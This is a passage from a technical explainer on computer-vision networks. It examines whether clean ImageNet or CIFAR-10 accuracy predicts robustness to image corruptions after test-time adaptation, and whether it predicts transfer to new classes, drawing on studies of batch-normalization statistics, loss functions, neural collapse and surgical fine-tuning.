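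Schneider and colleagues also measured how far each corruption moved the statistics from their stored values. Corruptions that moved them further tended to cause more errors, as expected if the stored statistics were an important part of the problem. The distance still predicted errors after adaptation, so correcting each channel's mean and standard deviation doesn't remove all the damage.

The number of images available matters, because statistics from very few images are unreliable. With only new statistics, Schneider and colleagues needed about 8 images to do better than the stored ones, and the benefit levelled off after 16 to 32. With fewer images, it is better to mix old and new:

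$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{stored}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of new images, and a larger $N$ gives the stored mean more weight. The same formula applies to the variance. With $N = 16$ and a single image, the new statistics get a weight of 1/17, which was enough to improve the ResNet-50.

The method did not help every network. It cut the error of a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6% to 56.7%. When the same design was trained first on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the error barely changed (51.7% to 51.6%), and for a larger version it rose from 45.7% to 47.3%. These networks may have already seen enough varied images in training for their stored statistics to work well.

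### Restoring the line for noise

Adaptation could raise average accuracy without making clean accuracy a better predictor, because it could help some networks much more than others. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested for such differences in CIFAR-10 networks of many designs, including ResNets, VGGs and MobileNets, using images with Gaussian noise at severity 5. Before adaptation, networks with clean accuracies of around 92% to 95% scored from about 10% to 50% on the noisy images.

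Recalculating the batch-normalization statistics almost completely restored the line. The table also shows how similar the features of each class were in clean and noisy images, where 1 means that their means point in the same direction or that their covariances have the same shape:

| Networks | $R^2$ | Similarity of means | Similarity of covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, stored statistics | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
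| Batch normalization, new statistics | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Layer normalization, no adaptation | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| No normalization, no adaptation | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Kim and colleagues give the first $R^2$ as 0.39 elsewhere in the paper, but the fit is weak with either value. TENT, a method that also adjusts the settings of the batch-normalization layers to make the network's predictions more confident, raised the $R^2$ to a rounded 1.0.

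The last two columns connect this result with the Gaussian model. In the pixels, Gaussian noise changes the shape of the covariance, which breaks the linear trend. In the features of the adapted networks, the noise left the direction of the means unchanged and the shape of the covariances nearly unchanged, so it acted almost like a rescaling. The output layer is a linear classifier on those features, as the model requires.

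Kim and colleagues then estimated $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ from the features. The model predicted a slope of 0.751, and the fitted line had a slope of 0.758. The match was looser for networks saved at different points in training (0.782 predicted, 0.838 fitted). These comparisons test only the slope, although the model also predicts that the line passes through the origin. They make the explanation more convincing, but Kim and colleagues don't claim to have proved why adaptation has this effect on the features.

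On ImageNet-C, networks still lost about 40 percentage points of accuracy to shot noise after adaptation, yet their accuracy plotted against clean accuracy lay close to a line. This rules out the trivial explanation that adaptation brings accuracy on corrupted images so close to clean accuracy that the results have to lie near a line.

The restored line also made clean accuracy useful for choosing between networks. Among CIFAR-10 networks of different designs adapted with TENT, the one with the highest clean accuracy scored within 0.03 points of the best on CIFAR-10-C. Kim and colleagues measured both accuracies after updating each network on corrupted images, whereas publishers normally report clean accuracy without that update. Anyone using the line to choose a network would first have to update and measure the candidates in the same way.

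### Where adaptation fails

Networks without batch normalization have no stored batch statistics to replace. In networks with no normalization at all, the $R^2$ between clean accuracy and accuracy under noise was just 0.29, so these statistics aren't the only reason clean accuracy predicts noise robustness poorly. Kim and colleagues suggest that such networks spread the effect of a shift across all their weights, which makes it harder to remove.

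Many vision transformers use layer normalization, which calculates its statistics from each image separately. Kim and colleagues adapted these models with a method called SAR, which strengthened the linear trends on ImageNet-C, but less consistently than methods that work on batch normalization.

Adapting only the output layer is also less effective. T3A, a method of this type, raised $R^2$ on the noisy CIFAR-10 images substantially, to 0.80. This is still well short of 0.99, perhaps because the features themselves remain misaligned.

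The adaptation method's settings can also weaken the link between clean and corrupted accuracy. On ImageNet-C, networks that TENT adapted with very small learning rates deviated from the linear trend between the two. Choosing the learning rate by clean accuracy gave a network 9.7 points worse on corrupted images than the best one available, compared with 0.7 points worse on CIFAR-10-C.

Adaptation may also leave accuracy unchanged or reduce it. This happened on some new sets of clean photographs, where clean accuracy was already a good predictor. The points stayed on a line, so a buyer could still have predicted the result from clean accuracy.

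Recalculated statistics work best when many images share the same corruption. A fixed camera in constantly poor light can supply a batch of such images, and they don't need labels. An app that receives one photograph at a time from many different phones can't, so it would have to rely mostly on the stored statistics.

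## When does clean accuracy predict transfer to new classes?

Clean accuracy predicts transfer well across networks that differ in design but share a training recipe. It is often a poor predictor for networks of the same design trained in different ways, and the more accurate network can have worse features for transfer. Most of the evidence for both claims comes from networks trained on ImageNet.

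### Sixteen designs, one recipe

The best evidence for clean accuracy is the correlation of 0.99 that Kornblith and colleagues found between ImageNet accuracy and probe accuracy on other datasets. Their 16 networks had ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, and the 12 datasets covered food, birds, cars, aircraft, textures and scenes, among other things. They also fine-tuned each network, trained each design from random weights on the new datasets, and repeated the probe test with publicly released weights:

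| Networks | How they learned the new task | $r$ | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet with one recipe | Probe on frozen features | 0.99 | 95% |
| Trained on ImageNet with one recipe | Fine-tuning | 0.96 | 91% |
| Random starting weights | Training from scratch | 0.55 | 69% |
| Publicly released ImageNet weights | Probe on frozen features | 0.37 | 62% |

The last column uses the same approximate formula as the earlier tables. Each correlation uses accuracy averaged over the 12 datasets, so accuracy on a single dataset may follow ImageNet accuracy less closely.

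The networks in the third row were trained without any ImageNet images. On the five datasets with more than 10,000 training images, their accuracy still had a correlation of 0.86 with the ImageNet accuracy of the same design. On the seven smaller datasets, the correlation was only 0.29. A design that works well on ImageNet therefore tends to work well on other large datasets, and ImageNet accuracy partly reflects how good the design is.

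Some of the 12 datasets also don't test only new classes. ImageNet has 59 classes of birds and most of the cat and dog breeds in Oxford-IIIT Pets, so a network's features may already separate many of the classes in these datasets.

### Settings that help only on ImageNet

Kornblith and colleagues traced the low correlation for public weights to differences in how the publishers had trained the networks. They found four choices, all used for a family of designs called Inception, that made frozen features worse:

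- label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class slightly less than 100% probability and to spread the rest over the other classes
- dropout, which randomly switches off some of the features during training
- an auxiliary head, which is a second output layer attached partway through the network
- batch normalization without its usual scale parameter, an adjustable multiplier for each channel

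These settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than 1 point. But the gap in transfer accuracy between the usual Inception settings and the best ones was about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 networks, which were 9 points apart on ImageNet.

The public weights for NASNet-A Large, one of the designs, have an ImageNet accuracy of 82.7%. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained the network without these settings or another regularizer, they got only 80.8%, but the retrained features had higher average accuracy on the new datasets. Choosing between the two sets of weights by ImageNet accuracy would therefore have given worse features for transfer.

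The settings mattered much less after fine-tuning, so clean accuracy is a more reliable guide to transfer for users who have enough labelled images to fine-tune the whole network.

### Nine loss functions

A loss function measures how wrong a network's output is, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared nine losses and penalties by training eight ResNet-50 networks with each. The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy but the best frozen features for most new datasets.

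To find out why, they measured how tightly each loss packed the features of a class:

$$\text{class separation} = 1 - \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{within}}}{\bar{d}_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $\bar{d}_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between the feature vectors of two images from the same class, and $\bar{d}_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs of images. The distance depends only on the angle between the two vectors. A value of 0 means images of one class are as spread out as images in general, and a value of 1 means each class's feature vectors all point in the same direction.

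| Loss function | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Probe accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Probe accuracy, Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 76.9% | 60.3% |
| With label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 75.2% | 54.8% |
| With a penalty on large class scores | 77.7% | 0.60 | 72.3% | 48.3% |
| Cosine softmax (scores classes by angle) | 77.9% | 0.64 | 71.3% | 36.7% |
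| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 56.3% | 15.3% |

Cosine softmax raises accuracy by almost one point on ImageNet but lowers it by more than 23 points on Stanford Cars, which has 196 classes of car by make, model and year. Across the nine loss functions, greater class separation tended to go with lower average transfer accuracy (rank correlation −0.93). ImageNet accuracy predicts transfer much less reliably. Its correlation with accuracy on Stanford Cars is about 0.1 across all nine loss functions, and about −0.7 when squared error is excluded.

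Losses could differ in many other ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature of one loss, cosine softmax. As the temperature increased from 0.04 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.5% or 77.6%, while class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and accuracy on Stanford Cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. The lowest temperature, 0.01, gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy (74.9%) and the best features for nearly all the new datasets. This is better evidence that compact classes hurt transfer, because the rest of the training was nearly the same.

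Fine-tuning removed most of these differences too. Average accuracy on the new datasets was between 85.1% and 86.4% for all nine losses. A layer-by-layer comparison showed that the choice of loss mainly affected the last third of the network. Fine-tuning changes those layers substantially, which may explain why most of the differences disappeared.

### Two sets of weights for one design

PyTorch's v1 and v2 weights allow a similar test on networks that people actually download. Chou and colleagues trained linear probes on both sets of weights for 20 network designs, using nine datasets that included flowers, food, cars, aircraft, textures and skin lesions. The v2 weights have higher ImageNet accuracy, but their probes were more accurate in only 37.22% of the comparisons.

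Chou and colleagues also predicted the winners from two measures of the ImageNet features, effective dimension and effective utility. Both describe how the features of a class vary, and higher values should mean better transfer. They made a prediction only if both measures favoured the same set by more than the combined standard errors. These predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%).

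The two percentages don't cover the same comparisons. The 37.22% matches 67 of all 180, while the 126 come from the 14 designs whose results the paper lists. Counting the winners among the listed accuracies gives a fairer comparison:

| Designs | Comparisons | More accurate set won | Geometric prediction was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 convolutional networks | 99 | 26 | 80 |
| 3 vision transformers | 27 | 14 | 12 |
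| All 14 listed | 126 | 40 | 92 |
| The other 6 | 54 | 27 | – |

On the 126 comparisons, the more accurate set won 32%, the less accurate set won 67%, and there was one tie. (A conference poster by Chou and colleagues lists a fifteenth design, ResNeXt-101, for which the geometric prediction was right on five of nine datasets. Including it would lower the 73% to 72%.)

Someone who always chose the less accurate weights for these 14 designs would have been right 85 times (67%), only 7 fewer than the geometric measures. That entire lead comes from WideResNet-50, for which the measures correctly favoured v2 on eight of nine datasets. They favoured v1 for every other listed design. On the six other designs, though, always choosing the less accurate weights would have been right only about half the time.

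The 126 comparisons also provide much less evidence than 126 independent ones would. The nine results for each design all come from the same two sets of weights, and eight of the 11 convolutional networks belong to one family, RegNet.

v2 probably performed poorly because of how it was trained. Chou and colleagues note that its higher accuracy often comes from newer training recipes, which may include label smoothing. Label smoothing harmed frozen features in both earlier studies. But without the full recipes, we can't tell from this comparison which change was responsible.

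The results also depend on how new the classes are. On images of aircraft, v1 was ahead for 10 of the 11 convolutional networks, by 7 to 17 points. On Oxford-IIIT Pets, v2 was ahead for nine of the 11, though by less than 2 points. Kornblith and colleagues also found Pets to be the exception in their work on loss functions, with slightly higher class separation giving slightly better results. They matched 25 of its 37 breeds directly to ImageNet classes. Higher ImageNet accuracy seems more useful for transfer when most of the classes are already in ImageNet.

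### The vision transformers

The geometric measures did no better than chance overall on the three vision transformers. They were right on seven of nine datasets for the smallest, ViT-B/16, four for ViT-L/16 and one for ViT-H/14.

For these networks, Chou and colleagues labeled two kinds of weights "v1" and "v2". Their PyTorch names indicate that the v1 weights combine existing features with a linear output layer trained on ImageNet, while the v2 weights come from fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet. The comparison is therefore between features before and after fine-tuning, which is a much bigger change than a new training recipe.

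A drop in effective dimension doesn't always mean worse transfer. Fine-tuning made the classes more compact, as expected, and the effective dimension of ViT-L/16 fell from 9.56 to 6.49, the largest drop in the study. But its accuracy on aircraft rose from 45.5% to 55.8%, and the other two transformers improved by 7 and 8 points. Perhaps the networks learned features of object photographs during fine-tuning that helped more than the compression hurt.

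### How to measure the spread of a class

Researchers have proposed several measures of how much the features of a class vary. The measures below use only images from the original classes, so someone choosing a network can calculate them before collecting any new images.

Neural collapse is the name for what tends to happen to a classifier's features late in training. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list four signs of it:

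1. The features of each class shrink toward a single point, the class mean.
2. The class means move as far apart as possible, at equal distances from one another.
3. The weights of the output layer line up with the class means.
4. The network in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

The first sign is within-class compression. Chou and colleagues measured it with a score called NC1:

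$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{P}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $P$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features within classes, and $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means. The $\dagger$ marks a kind of inverse, so the formula in effect divides the variation within classes by the variation between them. A smaller NC1 means stronger collapse.

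Two other measures count the directions in which a class varies. Numerical rank is the number of directions with at least a thousandth as much variance as the strongest one. The participation ratio gives strong directions more weight. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance in direction $i$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

A class with a variance of 1 in each of four directions has a participation ratio of 4. If three of those variances fall to 0.1, the participation ratio drops to 1.6, but the numerical rank is still 4.

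Numerical rank comes from research on the "tunnel effect", the hypothesis that a network's later layers increasingly compress the features, making the features less useful for new kinds of images. According to Chou and colleagues, earlier studies found that probe accuracy on new classes falls from layer to layer as the numerical rank of the features falls.

### Critical dimension

Chou and colleagues based their two main measures on a framework called GLUE, which, unlike the previous measures, accounts for which variation matters for telling classes apart. It projects the features of two classes onto random spaces with fewer dimensions. Some projections leave the classes separable by a flat boundary, and others mix them. The critical dimension, $N_{\text{crit}}$, is the smallest number of dimensions at which at least half of the random projections keep the classes separable. Easily separated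 classes have a low critical dimension.

The theory behind GLUE expresses the critical dimension in terms of three properties of the classes:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P \cdot D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,\big(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2}\big)}$$

- The effective dimension, $D_{\text{eff}}$, is roughly the number of directions in which each class varies.
- The effective radius, $R_{\text{eff}}$, is the size of that variation relative to the distance of the class from the origin.
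- The effective utility, $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$, lies between 0 and 1. It is low if the network has compressed its classes without making them much easier to separate, and approaches 0 as each class shrinks to a point.

The calculation gives more weight to the points that matter most for drawing a boundary between the classes, so all three properties depend on that task.

For RegNet_X 1.6GF, for example, the v1 weights have an effective dimension of 11.35 and a utility of 0.935, while the v2 weights have 9.19 and 0.908. If both have a radius of 1, the formula gives a critical dimension for two classes of 12.1 for v1 and 10.1 for v2, so the v2 classes are easier to separate. This fits v2's higher ImageNet accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 77.0% for v1. But v1 had higher probe accuracy on eight of the nine new datasets.

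Chou and colleagues also calculated these measures for their CIFAR-10 networks. This table gives the lowest and highest correlations with probe accuracy on CIFAR-100 across the ten combinations of design and optimizer:

| Measure on CIFAR-10 test images | Lowest $r$ | Highest $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | −0.96 | 0.76 |
| NC1 | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.94 |
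| Effective dimension | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Effective radius | −0.93 | 0.38 |
| Effective utility | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Effective dimension and utility stand out because their correlations are always positive and at least moderately strong. Someone comparing two networks from one of these sets would know the direction of the relation without knowing the design or optimizer. The two measures stood out less on the ImageNet weights. There, Chou and colleagues tried measures alone and in pairs, and 62% to 76% of the predictions these gave were correct. Some matched or slightly outperformed effective dimension and utility used together.

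More variation isn't always better. A network with random weights has a very high effective dimension but poor features, so Chou and colleagues limit their claim to trained networks with similar clean accuracy.

### Why compact classes can transfer worse

These measures describe how easily the old classes can be separated. A network can make those classes more compact by discarding information that new classes need, which is why easier separation comes with worse transfer.

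A CIFAR-10 network has to distinguish cats from dogs. Whether a cat has stripes or spots doesn't help with that, so the network can make its representations of cats more compact by ignoring fur pattern. But fur pattern would help a probe distinguish tigers from leopards in CIFAR-100.

Kornblith and colleagues tested this explanation in their study of loss functions by replacing the output layers of their ImageNet networks with new ones, trained on 40,000 ImageNet images that the networks had not trained on. The ranking of the features reversed. Softmax cross-entropy features, which had transferred best, were the worst for relearning the ImageNet classes, and features with higher class separation did substantially better. Kornblith and colleagues describe these more compact features as having "overfit" to the original classes rather than to the original images.

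Compression doesn't have to destroy information, however. Suppose one feature measures stripes, with an average of 1 for tigers and −1 for leopards and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each. The boundary is two standard deviations from each mean, so a probe that uses this feature gets 97.7% right. Now suppose that training on CIFAR-10 changes the feature in one of two ways:

| Change to the feature | Means | Standard deviation | Probe accuracy |
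|---|---|---|---|
| None | ±1 | 0.5 | 97.7% |
| Everything shrinks to a tenth | ±0.1 | 0.05 | 97.7% |
| Only the difference due to stripes shrinks | ±0.1 | 0.5 | 57.9% |

In the second row, the probe can make up for the shrinking by giving the feature ten times the weight. In the third row, larger weights don't help because they magnify the irrelevant variation just as much. Shrinking therefore matters only if the useful differences shrink relative to everything else.

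This could explain why the correlations for effective radius are mostly negative while those for effective dimension are all positive. Networks with a smaller radius tended to transfer better in nine of the ten CIFAR-10 sets. A probe can use each direction in which a class varies, so a small class that varies in many directions can be more useful to it than a large class that varies in only a few. NC1 combines the size of the variation with the number of directions. Its correlations were positive for all five designs trained with SGD but negative for three of the five trained with AdamW.

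### When compact classes transfer well

Other researchers have argued that neural collapse helps transfer. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measured it for two classes at a time, dividing the average variance within the classes by the squared distance between their means:

$$V_f(Q_1, Q_2) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_f(Q_1) + \mathrm{Var}_f(Q_2)}{2\,\|\mu_f(Q_1) - \mu_f(Q_2)\|^2}$$

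They proved that if a network collapses the classes it trained on, it should also collapse new classes, provided that there are many training classes, each with many images, and the new classes come from the same distribution as the old ones. The proof also requires the network to keep the means of different classes apart. If the new classes do collapse, a few labelled images of each are enough. For $k$ classes with $n$ labelled images each, a classifier that picks the nearest class mean has an expected error of at most

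$$16\,(k-1)\,V_f\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With five classes and five images of each, a $V_f$ of 0.001 guarantees an error below 8%. Above about 0.013, the formula allows an error of 100%. Much better guarantees hold if the features follow a normal distribution.

Galanti and colleagues trained networks on 5 to 60 classes and tested them on new ones, with five labelled images per class. $V_f$ fell on the original classes during training. Networks trained on more classes collapsed more strongly on the new classes and classified them more accurately. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) reports the same pattern, and a review of the field, *Neural Collapse* (2022), describes the theory as showing that collapse leads to small transfer errors when there are enough original classes and images.

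Harun and colleagues found the opposite relation. They trained a VGG17 network on 100 ImageNet classes, then measured collapse and transfer at several of its layers. Layers with stronger collapse transferred worse to four new datasets (correlation −0.60), but were better at recognizing that an image belongs to none of the known classes (correlation 0.77). Because the study compares layers of one network, the result on its own is better evidence about where to attach a probe than about which network to choose.

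But Harun and colleagues also changed the amount of collapse directly. They added a loss term that pushes each image's features away from the most similar ones in the batch, and attached extra layers designed to collapse instead. They report that taking features for new classes from the less collapsed part of the network improved transfer. Together with the temperature experiment on cosine softmax, this suggests that collapse itself causes some of the harm.

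The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because their dispute is about collapse of the old classes. Collapse of the new classes is almost certainly good, since it means that a simple classifier can tell them apart. Even in the experiments of Galanti and colleagues, networks trained on more classes usually had weaker collapse on those classes, because the task was harder, but still transferred better to new ones.

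The new classes also differed from the old ones in how finely they divided objects. Galanti and colleagues split a dataset's classes at random, so their old and new classes were equally fine. ImageNet has only ten classes of car, and a network that has learned to treat all sports cars alike is poorly suited to telling 196 car models apart. CIFAR-10 has far too few classes for the theory to guarantee much about transfer to CIFAR-100.

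The number of labels may matter too. With five images per class, a probe can easily fit irrelevant variation, so discarding variation could help. With 500 per class, as in CIFAR-100, the probe can learn which variation is useful. Results with few labels are mixed, however. Kornblith and colleagues' paper on loss functions cites one study in which higher class separation improved accuracy with few labels and another in which a change to the loss lowered separation and raised accuracy.

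A buyer who wants to recognize new kinds of object should therefore ask why one network has an extra half point of clean accuracy. If it has a better design and both networks were trained with the same recipe, it is a sensible choice. If the two networks have the same design, the training recipe matters more than the half point. The buyer can compare the networks directly by training a probe on each one's frozen features with some labelled images of the new objects. In their study of 16 designs, Kornblith and colleagues found that with 47 to 800 labelled images in total, such a probe did about as well as fine-tuning or better, so a buyer with few labels may well end up using the probe anyway.

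## Why does keeping the same classes change what predicts success?

Clean accuracy depends on both a network's features and its output layer. A test on corrupted images keeps both, while a test on new classes discards the output layer, which contributed to the clean accuracy. This may explain why clean accuracy predicted performance on corrupted images better than performance on new classes in Chou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sweep. The sweep can't confirm this explanation, because the classes and the output layer always changed together.

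### Turning the corruption down to zero

A researcher can make a corruption as weak as they like. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of zero leaves every image unchanged, so every network's corrupted accuracy equals its clean accuracy, and clean accuracy predicts corrupted accuracy perfectly.

A network's accuracy on clean and corrupted images must also be similar when the corruption changes few of its answers. If the corruption changes a smaller share of each network's answers than half the gap between two networks' clean accuracies, the network that scores higher on clean images must also score higher on corrupted ones. This guarantee is useful for networks whose clean accuracies are far apart, but almost useless for the buyer's two, whose clean accuracies are close.

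The guarantee weakens as the corruption gets stronger. If noise changes half of a network's answers, the ranking by clean accuracy need not hold, and Miller and colleagues found that how well it holds depends strongly on the choice of corruption. If this argument is right, the correlation between clean and corrupted accuracy for a given set of networks should generally fall from severity 1 to severity 5, which is easy to check on CIFAR-10-C.

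New classes have no such setting. The nearest equivalent would be to train a new output layer on the old classes, which isn't a class shift at all. Once the classes change, clean accuracy and probe accuracy no longer limit each other, as two extreme cases show:

- Suppose a network puts every image, old or new, exactly on one of ten points in feature space, one for each CIFAR-10 class. Its clean accuracy can be 100%. But a probe can then give only ten different answers, so with 100 equally common new classes it can't be right more than 10% of the time.
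- Shuffling the ten rows of a good network's output layer can cut its clean accuracy to almost zero. Its probe accuracy stays exactly the same, because the probe never uses those rows.

### Old boundaries and new ones

An image of class $y$ with features $h$ is on the right side of the output layer's boundary with class $k$ if

$$(w_y - w_k)^\top h + b_y - b_k > 0$$

Here $w_y$ and $w_k$ are the two classes' rows of weights, and $b_y$ and $b_k$ are their constants. A corruption that moves the features by $\delta$ changes the left side by $(w_y - w_k)^\top \delta$. The answer stays correct if the left side remains positive for every other class $k$.

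To classify a corrupted image correctly, a network must keep the image's features on the right side of the boundaries fixed during training. Clean accuracy measures the share of images that start on the right side, but not how far they start from the boundary or how far the corruption will push them. Gaussian noise can therefore change how networks rank in accuracy even though their boundaries haven't moved.

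The formula also shows that the old task uses little of the feature space. Only differences between rows matter, and ten rows have at most nine independent differences. With 512 features, at least 503 independent directions have no effect on the network's answers, whether the images are clean or corrupted. A probe for 100 new classes can use up to 99 directions, none of which need be among the old nine. Two networks could match in the nine directions that the output layer uses, and so have identical clean and corrupted scores, but differ completely in the rest.

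In practice, training on the old task also tends to shrink the variation in the other directions, which is part of within-class compression. How much it shrinks depends on the training settings, and clean accuracy doesn't measure it.

### A feature that the old task didn't need

Two hypothetical networks classify images as cars or trucks. Both have a feature for shape, which averages 1 for trucks and −1 for cars, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. The boundary is at zero, two standard deviations from each mean, so both networks have a clean accuracy of 97.7%.

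One network also has a feature for colour. Cars and trucks come in the same colours, so its output layer gives this feature no weight. The other network has discarded colour. Now suppose the buyer wants to tell lemons from limes. The shape feature is the same for both fruits, but the colour feature averages 1 for lemons and −1 for limes, again with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Test | Network with colour | Network without colour |
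|---|---|---|
| Cars and trucks, clean | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Cars and trucks, noise of 0.25 added to each feature | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| Cars and trucks, noise of 0.5 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Cars and trucks, noise of 1 | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Lemons and limes, clean, with a linear probe | 97.7% | 50.0% |

No test on cars and trucks can distinguish these networks, however noisy the images are. When classifying fruit, the probe on the network without colour can do no better than chance, even with more labelled images of fruit.

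A small change to the example makes clean accuracy misleading as well as uninformative. Suppose that, because of some quirk in the training photographs, the output layer gives colour 0.3 times the weight of shape. In the test photographs, colour varies at random with a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the class, so using it only adds error:

| Test | Network with colour | Network without colour |
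|---|---|---|
| Cars and trucks, clean | 95.7% | 97.7% |
| Cars and trucks, noise of 0.5 | 89.9% | 92.1% |
| Lemons and limes, clean, with a linear probe | 97.7% | 50.0% |

The network with higher clean accuracy is now better on noisy images but useless for the new classes. A mechanism like this could produce negative correlations such as the −0.96 that Chou and colleagues found for VGG-19, though the example doesn't show that it did.

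*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) reports that in real networks, if ordinary training learns some useful features poorly, later training aimed at the shift can hardly recover them, which limits accuracy. It studies misleading cues, such as backgrounds that go with a class in training but not afterward. Missing features can therefore cause failures on the old classes as well as new ones.

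### Two changes at once

The comparison by Chou and colleagues covers only two of four possible combinations:

| | Original output layer | New output layer |
|---|---|---|
| Old classes, corrupted images | Clean accuracy was the best predictor | Not reported |
| New classes, clean images | No correct answer available | Clean accuracy was an unreliable predictor |

They conclude that the link between compressed features and poor performance is specific to shifts in the classes. But the results would look the same if the link were specific to tests with a new output layer. Clean accuracy partly reflects how well the old output layer suits the features, and a test that replaces this layer doesn't measure that part, even if the classes stay the same.

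Several studies show that the output layer can greatly affect accuracy even when the classes stay the same. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water, so a network that relies on the background will misclassify a waterbird shown on land. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports a network that was only 24.1% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background. Retraining just the output layer, with about 500 images, raised this to 88%, so the features were already good enough and the old output layer was using them badly.

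Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, found something similar when the source of the images changed. They trained networks on several kinds of images, froze the features, and retrained the output layer with labelled examples that included the unseen kind. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods. It was usually close to the accuracy from training the whole network on every kind of image, though on a few kinds it was about 5 points lower.

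Retraining the output layer on shifted data raises accuracy more when more labels are available. In *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), a network trained on clip art, product pictures and photographs had 62.9% accuracy on art with its original output layer, 68.0% after retraining that layer on 20% of the art images, and 74.7% after retraining it on 80%. *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (2022) reports large gains for every model tested and recommends retraining the output layer on a little shifted data as standard practice, so that a poor output layer doesn't hide good features.

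A change of background or artistic style differs from noise or blur. We also can't tell from a gain in accuracy whether clean accuracy predicts the new score. If retraining added 10 points to every network, their order wouldn't change.

### Which layers need to change?

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested corruptions and changes of label separately in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. They took a trained network and fine-tuned one block of layers on a small set of labelled images from the shifted data, while keeping the rest frozen. They compared this with fine-tuning all the layers.

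For CIFAR-10-C, they used 1,000 labelled images per corruption at severity 5 and averaged the results over 14 corruptions. To test a change of labels, they built CIFAR-Flip, which keeps the images clean but reverses the numbering of the ten classes, so airplanes are labelled "truck" and trucks are labelled "airplane".

| Shift | No tuning | All layers tuned | Best single block tuned | Best block |
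|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First |
| ImageNet-C | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First |
| CIFAR-Flip | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Output layer |

These results fit the argument about fixed boundaries. A corruption changes the network's input, and adjusting the early layers can bring the features back to where the old boundaries work. CIFAR-Flip leaves the features as useful as before, and reversing the order of the output layer's rows corrects the answers.

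But CIFAR-Flip renames the same ten groups of images instead of testing new classes, so the network never needs a distinction it might have discarded. Its 93.8% result shows that a new output layer can assign new names to old classes, which is much easier than telling lemons from limes.

Lee and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a simple two-layer network that computes $v^\top\phi(Bx)$, where $B$ and $v$ hold the weights of the first and second layers and $\phi$ replaces negative values with zero. If a corruption multiplies every image by an invertible matrix $A$, replacing $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ undoes it exactly. Changing $v$ may not help. If $A$ reverses every sign, for example, $\phi$ can turn all the values into zeros, and the output is then zero for any $v$. If instead the correct outputs change sign, replacing $v$ with $-v$ solves the problem, but changing $B$ may not.

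The proof covers some kinds of blur, which mix neighbouring pixels in the same way in every image. It doesn't cover pixellation, which destroys detail, or noise, which adds a different random pattern to each image.

Tuning the early layers did help with noise in a further experiment without labels. Lee and colleagues used a method called MEMO, which makes several altered copies of a test image and adjusts the network to give a confident average prediction for them. These are the results when the adjustments accumulated from one image to the next:

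| Layers adjusted | Average over 10 corruptions | Gaussian noise | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 51.6% | 85.9% |
| First layer | 75.4% | 68.1% | 86.7% |
| All layers | 69.7% | 51.5% | 86.8% |
| Output layer | 67.8% | 51.6% | 86.0% |

Adjusting the output layer with MEMO had almost no effect. This is only weak evidence about a linear probe, because MEMO uses no labels, and a probe trained on 1,000 labelled noisy images could change the layer much more.

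Another experiment did use labels. Lee and colleagues damaged part of a CIFAR-10 network by adding random noise to its weights, then tuned one part at a time:

| Damaged part | Accuracy after tuning that part | Accuracy after tuning only the output layer |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 33.7% |
| Second block | 92.6% | 34.8% |
| Third block | 92.1% | 62.0% |
| Output layer | 91.8% | 91.8% |

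A new output layer can't repair much of the damage done early in the network. If a corruption did similar damage, a probe on corrupted images would still score badly, because the information would be gone or in a form that a linear classifier can't use. But these figures come from adding noise to the weights, not the images, so they can't replace a direct test on corrupted images.

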